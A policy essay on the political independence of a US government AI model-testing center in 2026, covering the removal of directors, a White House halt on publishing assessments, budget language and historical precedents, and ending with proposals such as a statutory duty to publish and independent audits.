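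| Decision | Main lever | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems the Center tests | Command, backed by money | The administration's AI Action Plan told it to evaluate Chinese models |
| How it tests them | Money | A small computing budget can make a model look weaker than it is |
| What it finds | Appointment | A director who fears dismissal may soften a report |
| Whether it publishes | Command | White House officials halted its public reports in June 2026 |

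Elected officials have a fair claim to decide which systems the Center tests, because they answer to voters for how the government spends money and responds to threats. That claim does not extend to deciding what the tests find. Whether officials should control publication is a harder question, because some results would help an attacker.

### Leadership, publication and supervision in 2026

Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, started as the Center's director on Monday, April 20. The White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report quoted by Slashdot (2026). The Post's sources said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, and one said some senior White House figures had not known about his selection beforehand. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pentagon head Pete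 Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk.

The Commerce Department gave a milder version, reported by Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, in which it selected someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring process. In that version, Burns had not fully taken up the job, and the department made the decision itself. A Wall Street Journal article, republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, supports the Post. It reports that Burns was days into leading the Center when the White House abruptly asked him to resign.

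Burns would have overseen tests of his former employer's models, which was a legitimate reason for concern. But agencies usually handle such conflicts by keeping the official out of decisions about that company. None of these reports connects his removal to a test result, but any later director could see that the White House was willing to dismiss the head of the Center within a week.

His replacement was Chris Fall, a scientist who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. In May, according to the Journal, White House officials told the Center to take down its announcement of new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI while the White House finished an executive order. Trump signed that order, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. About a week later the Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told the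 Center to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration carried out the order.

The administration justified the halt on security grounds. Under the order, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop classified benchmarks of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director also decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, as Budd (2026) described in a June 26 letter to the White House. Criminals can learn from a public report which freely available model is best at breaking into computers, and a government that has just found a dangerous ability may need time to warn the people at risk.

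However, according to the Journal's sources, some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing, and some resented an order that they believed gave a new group work the Center was already doing. A White House spokeswoman responded that many agencies were contributing and "working closely together". Both security concerns and a desire for control could have motivated the halt, but the security argument is weaker than it looks because Britain's AISI tests many of the same models and kept publishing.

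Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, shared the Democrats' concern. In a letter, he accepted the need for the NSA's expertise but asked the White House to let the Center publish its research "to the extent possible". He pointed out that the Center's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

The halt came at a bad time for outside scrutiny. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down worldwide within hours, and the department did not fully lift the controls until June 30. The Center had apparently tested one of the models just before the order. Outsiders could not see the results, which might have helped them judge whether the danger justified the order.

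The Center did publish two more assessments in July, both of Chinese models. It finished its work on GLM-5.2 on July 8 and released the findings on July 17. On July 23, a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the Center and AISI released NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Attackers could use that information as easily as defenders, so the administration evidently did not consider every finding about hacking too dangerous to publish.

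In December 2025 the Center published an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, which brings its known published model evaluations to at least seven. The evaluation included a Chinese Communist Party "alignment score", which NIST defined as the average percentage of party talking points that the model agreed with when evaluators asked it questions from a fixed set. The key findings on GLM-5.2 contain no such score, and neither does the Kimi K3 assessment, which covers only hacking. The evaluators said the way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 had limited them to a few cyber tests, which would explain the missing score. No similar explanation accompanied the GLM-5.2 findings.

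Fall resigned on July 20, between those two publications, after three months in the job. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary and that Arvind Raman, NIST's new director, had already been reviewing candidates. Raman also became the Center's acting director. According to Quartz (2026), the department gave no reason for the departure. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the Center still didn't have one in November.

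On August 3 five Democratic senators sent the administration more questions, asking which officials evaluate the risk of AI models, what part the Center plays, and whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, and argued that a dependable process must be based in statute. Ten days later Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick for the "specific justifications" for the directors' departures, the deleted announcement and the blocked reports. Khanna (2026) also asked whether the Center would go on testing Chinese models for propaganda. He described Fall as ousted too, which the public evidence does not establish.

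Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the administration's rules for reviewing AI models before release, and sued to get them. The government handed over 132 pages in September, but these revealed the rules only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

On October 12 the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the Center to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser. CNA relays two explanations from the report. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the Center's leaders needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI. A senior Commerce official said that six months earlier Lutnick himself had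 invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the Center. If so, the White House had helped run the Center since about the time Burns left, and the October plan made that arrangement more formal.

Two former government officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that by early November the Center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Later that month the White House replaced Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. A person familiar with the change said Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. The stability of an informal reporting line depends on who the supervisors are, and Cairncross, one of the Center's two new supervisors, was replaced about a month after the plan became public.

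The Center kept issuing guidance throughout, including the November draft in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Guidance covers how companies should test and doesn't name any model as dangerous, so the White House has little reason to intervene.

### Whether closeness to the President helps

The critics mainly fear that officials will alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. So far, no public evidence shows that anyone changed a result in 2026, but most results are unpublished, so outsiders would be unlikely to notice if someone did. The missing censorship scores point to a less visible risk, that officials will publish only accurate results but withhold the inconvenient ones.

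The move has some merit, because officials who work near the President's advisers are more likely to hear about major decisions in time to affect them. In June the administration made such decisions about Anthropic's models with little input from the Center. AISI still publishes its results even though its chief technology officer advises the Prime Minister, so closeness to a head of government does not by itself stop a testing office from reporting its findings.

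Others hope it would also bring more money. The White House can't fund the Center from its own budget. Kratsios's office has 33 positions and a budget of just under $8 million, less than the Center's, according to the House Science Committee. He could instead press for a larger budget request or an exception in a stopgap law. The increase Trump has already requested is weak evidence for this, because the request went to Congress six months before the plan to move the three officials. The request for FY2028, due in early 2027, will be a better test.

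The Center's closeness to the White House could also keep its advice from Congress. Kratsios is director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, a post that requires Senate confirmation, and committees regularly call him to testify. He is also an assistant to the President, which involves giving confidential advice. If the Center's officials brief him in that role, the White House could more easily refuse to hand over what they told him. Democratic committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas from January, and Lau and colleagues report that the chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to industry. But a dispute over confidential advice could last longer than a model stays in use.

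### Steering through budget text

Officials can also influence the Center by stating what its money is for. The FY2027 request ties the Center's funding increase to the AI Action Plan and to "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". Part of the money would pay for publishing evaluations that promote free speech and American values.

The passages about the increase refer to systems made "in the U.S. and abroad" and do not single out China. The emphasis on China comes from the Action Plan, in which the administration told the Center to study Chinese models for censorship and party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate". That phrase allows the administration to stop publication without departing from its own plan. NIST left the phrase out when it presented the Center's first DeepSeek evaluation as a response to this instruction.

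A government can reasonably ask for tests of foreign models, but asking for dominance specifies a result. A manager who has to defend next year's budget would find it easier to explain a report in which American models win. The Center's record is reassuring, however. It has acknowledged DeepSeek V4's low running costs, and it reported in July that GLM-5.2's hacking skills matched those of an American model released only five months earlier.

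"Free speech" is vaguer. Evaluators can measure it in a Chinese model by counting how often the model repeats the Chinese Communist Party's position, but to measure it in an American model, they would first have to agree on what counts as a fair answer to a disputed political question. A Republican or Democratic administration could use the phrase to search models for opinions it dislikes.

Vague budget text can lead an agency to drop work that Congress has not banned. In 1996 Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from using its injury-prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control". It also redirected $2.6 million, the amount the CDC had been spending on firearm research. Congress had not banned the research, but managers could not tell where research ended and advocacy began, and the CDC largely stopped funding the subject for more than 20 years. If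 Congress told the Center to avoid tests that "burden American innovation", its managers might well drop critical tests of American models without anyone ordering them to.

### The battery additive affair of 1953

In 1953, when NIST was the National Bureau of Standards, its director nearly lost his job over a test result. Jess Ritchie, a businessman in Oakland, California, sold a powder called AD-X2 that he said would revive worn-out car batteries. The powder was mostly sodium sulfate and magnesium sulfate, two cheap salts. The Bureau had tested battery additives for decades and found none that worked. It tested AD-X2 repeatedly and got the same result. The Post Office then barred Ritchie from selling the powder by mail because it considered his claims fraudulent.

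Ritchie had satisfied customers and friends in Congress. The Senate's small business committee arranged separate tests at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his supporters treated the results as proof that the powder worked. When President Dwight Eisenhower took office in January 1953, his Commerce Secretary, Sinclair Weeks, sided with Ritchie. The Post Office suspended its order at the Commerce Department's request, and in March Weeks demanded the resignation of the Bureau's director, Allen Astin. Weeks told the committee that the Bureau had not been objective enough because it ignored "the play of the marketplace". He objected to the Bureau's method as well as its finding, since he thought buyers' experience should count as evidence alongside laboratory tests.

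The plan failed within weeks. Scientific societies protested, and hundreds of the Bureau's staff threatened to resign. In April, Weeks let Astin stay on while a committee of the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the tests. He made Astin's reinstatement permanent in August, and that autumn the committee reported that the Bureau's work was sound and that AD-X2 was worthless. Astin ran the Bureau until 1969.

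Weeks used his power over the director's appointment and did not need to cut the Bureau's funding. Astin was able to stay on as director because the test result and method were already public. Newspapers could explain the dispute, other scientists could judge it, and the Academy had specific tests to review. After four days, Burns had no public result to defend. If a future director lost the job over an unpublished finding about an AI model, outsiders might not know the finding existed.

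The Center's staff also have less bargaining power than Astin's did. The Bureau had thousands of employees, and a mass resignation would have stopped work that the armed forces needed. If all of the Center's two dozen or so specialists quit, the NSA and AI companies could still test models, and the companies would offer most of those specialists more money. The Center would lose its expertise, but an official who sees it as a rival may accept that loss.

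### The Office of Technology Assessment, 1972–1995

Congress designed the Office of Technology Assessment to be more independent than the Center has ever been. The office advised Congress on subjects such as nuclear weapons, energy and medical technology. A board of 12 members of Congress, six from each chamber and six from each party, supervised it and appointed its director for a six-year term. Committees requested the studies, outside experts reviewed them, and the office published about 750 reports.

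By 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of roughly $22 million, about 1% of what Congress spent on itself. Republicans had just won both chambers and had promised to shrink government, beginning with Congress. Critics said the office's studies often took more than a year, too long to help with a bill already under debate, and that other bodies did similar work. Some Republicans also remembered its skeptical reports on President Reagan's plan for missile defense in space. Its defenders argued that a single study could save the government more than the office cost.

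The House voted to keep the office on a smaller budget, but the Senate did not, and the final bill provided only enough money to close it. Congress could do this without repealing the 1972 law, dismissing the director or disputing any particular report. The two-party board, the director's fixed term and the outside reviewers, which had protected the office's findings for two decades, could not prevent Congress from cutting its funding.

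The complaint about slow reports applies to the Center too. If it takes months to assess a model that the developer will soon replace, appropriators can easily argue for closing the Center. They may vote to close it because they dislike its conclusions or because they honestly doubt its usefulness, and its supporters can't easily prove which.

### Five possible protections

Congress could give the Center a separate account, with its own paragraph and sum in the appropriations act. NIST could then no longer spend the Center's share on other laboratories, and the law against withholding funds would cover that money. But a separate account would not have changed the events of 2026, because nobody took the Center's money away. It would also make the Center easier to defund. The Office of Technology Assessment had its own line in the budget, which members could delete. NIST's director could also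 no longer move money out of the Center if it performed badly, or into it when a crisis required more testing.

The Center's funds already don't expire, so the useful change would be for Congress to approve several years of funding in advance. The Center could then hire and sign contracts without waiting for the yearly spending bill, and a hostile majority would have to cancel approved funding instead of just declining to renew it. In 2026 this would have reduced the uncertainty over the Center's funding increase, but it would not have kept the directors from leaving or the reports from stopping.

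Granting money in advance would also weaken Congress against the White House. Appropriators can withhold part of an agency's funds until it meets a condition, and they could use the FY2027 bill to demand that the Center publish again. They would have less to bargain with if they had already granted five years of funding. They would do better to withhold money from the Secretary's own office, since withholding the Center's funds would punish the evaluators for an order from above.

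A statutory duty to publish would have made the most difference in 2026. Congress could require the Center to publish a summary of each evaluation within, for example, 90 days of finishing it. Officials who wanted to withhold something for security reasons would have to remove only the sensitive parts and explain the omission to named committees. Under such a law, the White House could not have stopped the reports with an informal instruction. It would have needed a written reason for each one, and Congress would have known how many there were.

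The exception would need careful drafting, because the administration justified the halt on security grounds and might claim that every result is sensitive. Managers could also avoid the duty by testing less or by never formally finishing an evaluation. A larger problem is that American developers give access to their unreleased models voluntarily, and some might stop if the law guaranteed publication of the models' faults. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring full reports on models that anyone can download, and shorter, later summaries for the rest. The Center has already endorsed openness for companies in the October guidance on runaway agents, which advises them to share details of incidents with the public "as early as feasible" where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

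A fixed term of four or six years, one possible response to what happened to Burns, would give the Center's director little protection unless the law also limited the reasons for dismissal. The head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics has a four-year term, but in August 2025 Trump fired Erika McEntarfer from that post hours after the bureau published weak employment figures. Congress could allow dismissal only for misconduct or neglect of duty. In Seila Law v. CFPB (2020), the Supreme Court struck down such a limit for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau but left room for limits on the dismissal of lower officials with narrow duties. The Center's director, who regulates nobody, might qualify.

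Even a strong version of the fixed term might not have kept Burns in the job, because if the Commerce Department was right that he was still being hired, his term had not begun. A fixed term would have done more to prevent the months without a permanent director, provided that Congress also set a deadline for filling the post. But a new President would have to work with a predecessor's choice, and a Secretary would find it hard to replace a director who was honest but ineffective. In a field that changes every few months, six years under the wrong director could do more damage than political pressure.

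Congress could have the Government Accountability Office or a panel of cleared experts audit a sample of the Center's evaluations every year, including unpublished ones. The auditors would compare the evaluators' original data with the final reports and ask who had requested changes. Congress could have learned from such an audit whether the Center dropped its censorship tests or ran them and withheld the scores, which is what Khanna wanted to know. The audit would not have kept Burns in his job or restarted publication. Audits would also help an honest administration, because the auditors could confirm that nobody had tampered with the results.

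An audit would cost little money. If two of the Center's technical staff spent three months a year answering auditors' questions, their time would cost about $175,000 at the Institute for Progress's rate, or 1.6% of the Center's base. But in an office of about two dozen people, those two might be most of a team. More people would also see details of dangerous capabilities and companies' secrets, so the auditors would need clearances and have to accept the same confidentiality rules as the evaluators.
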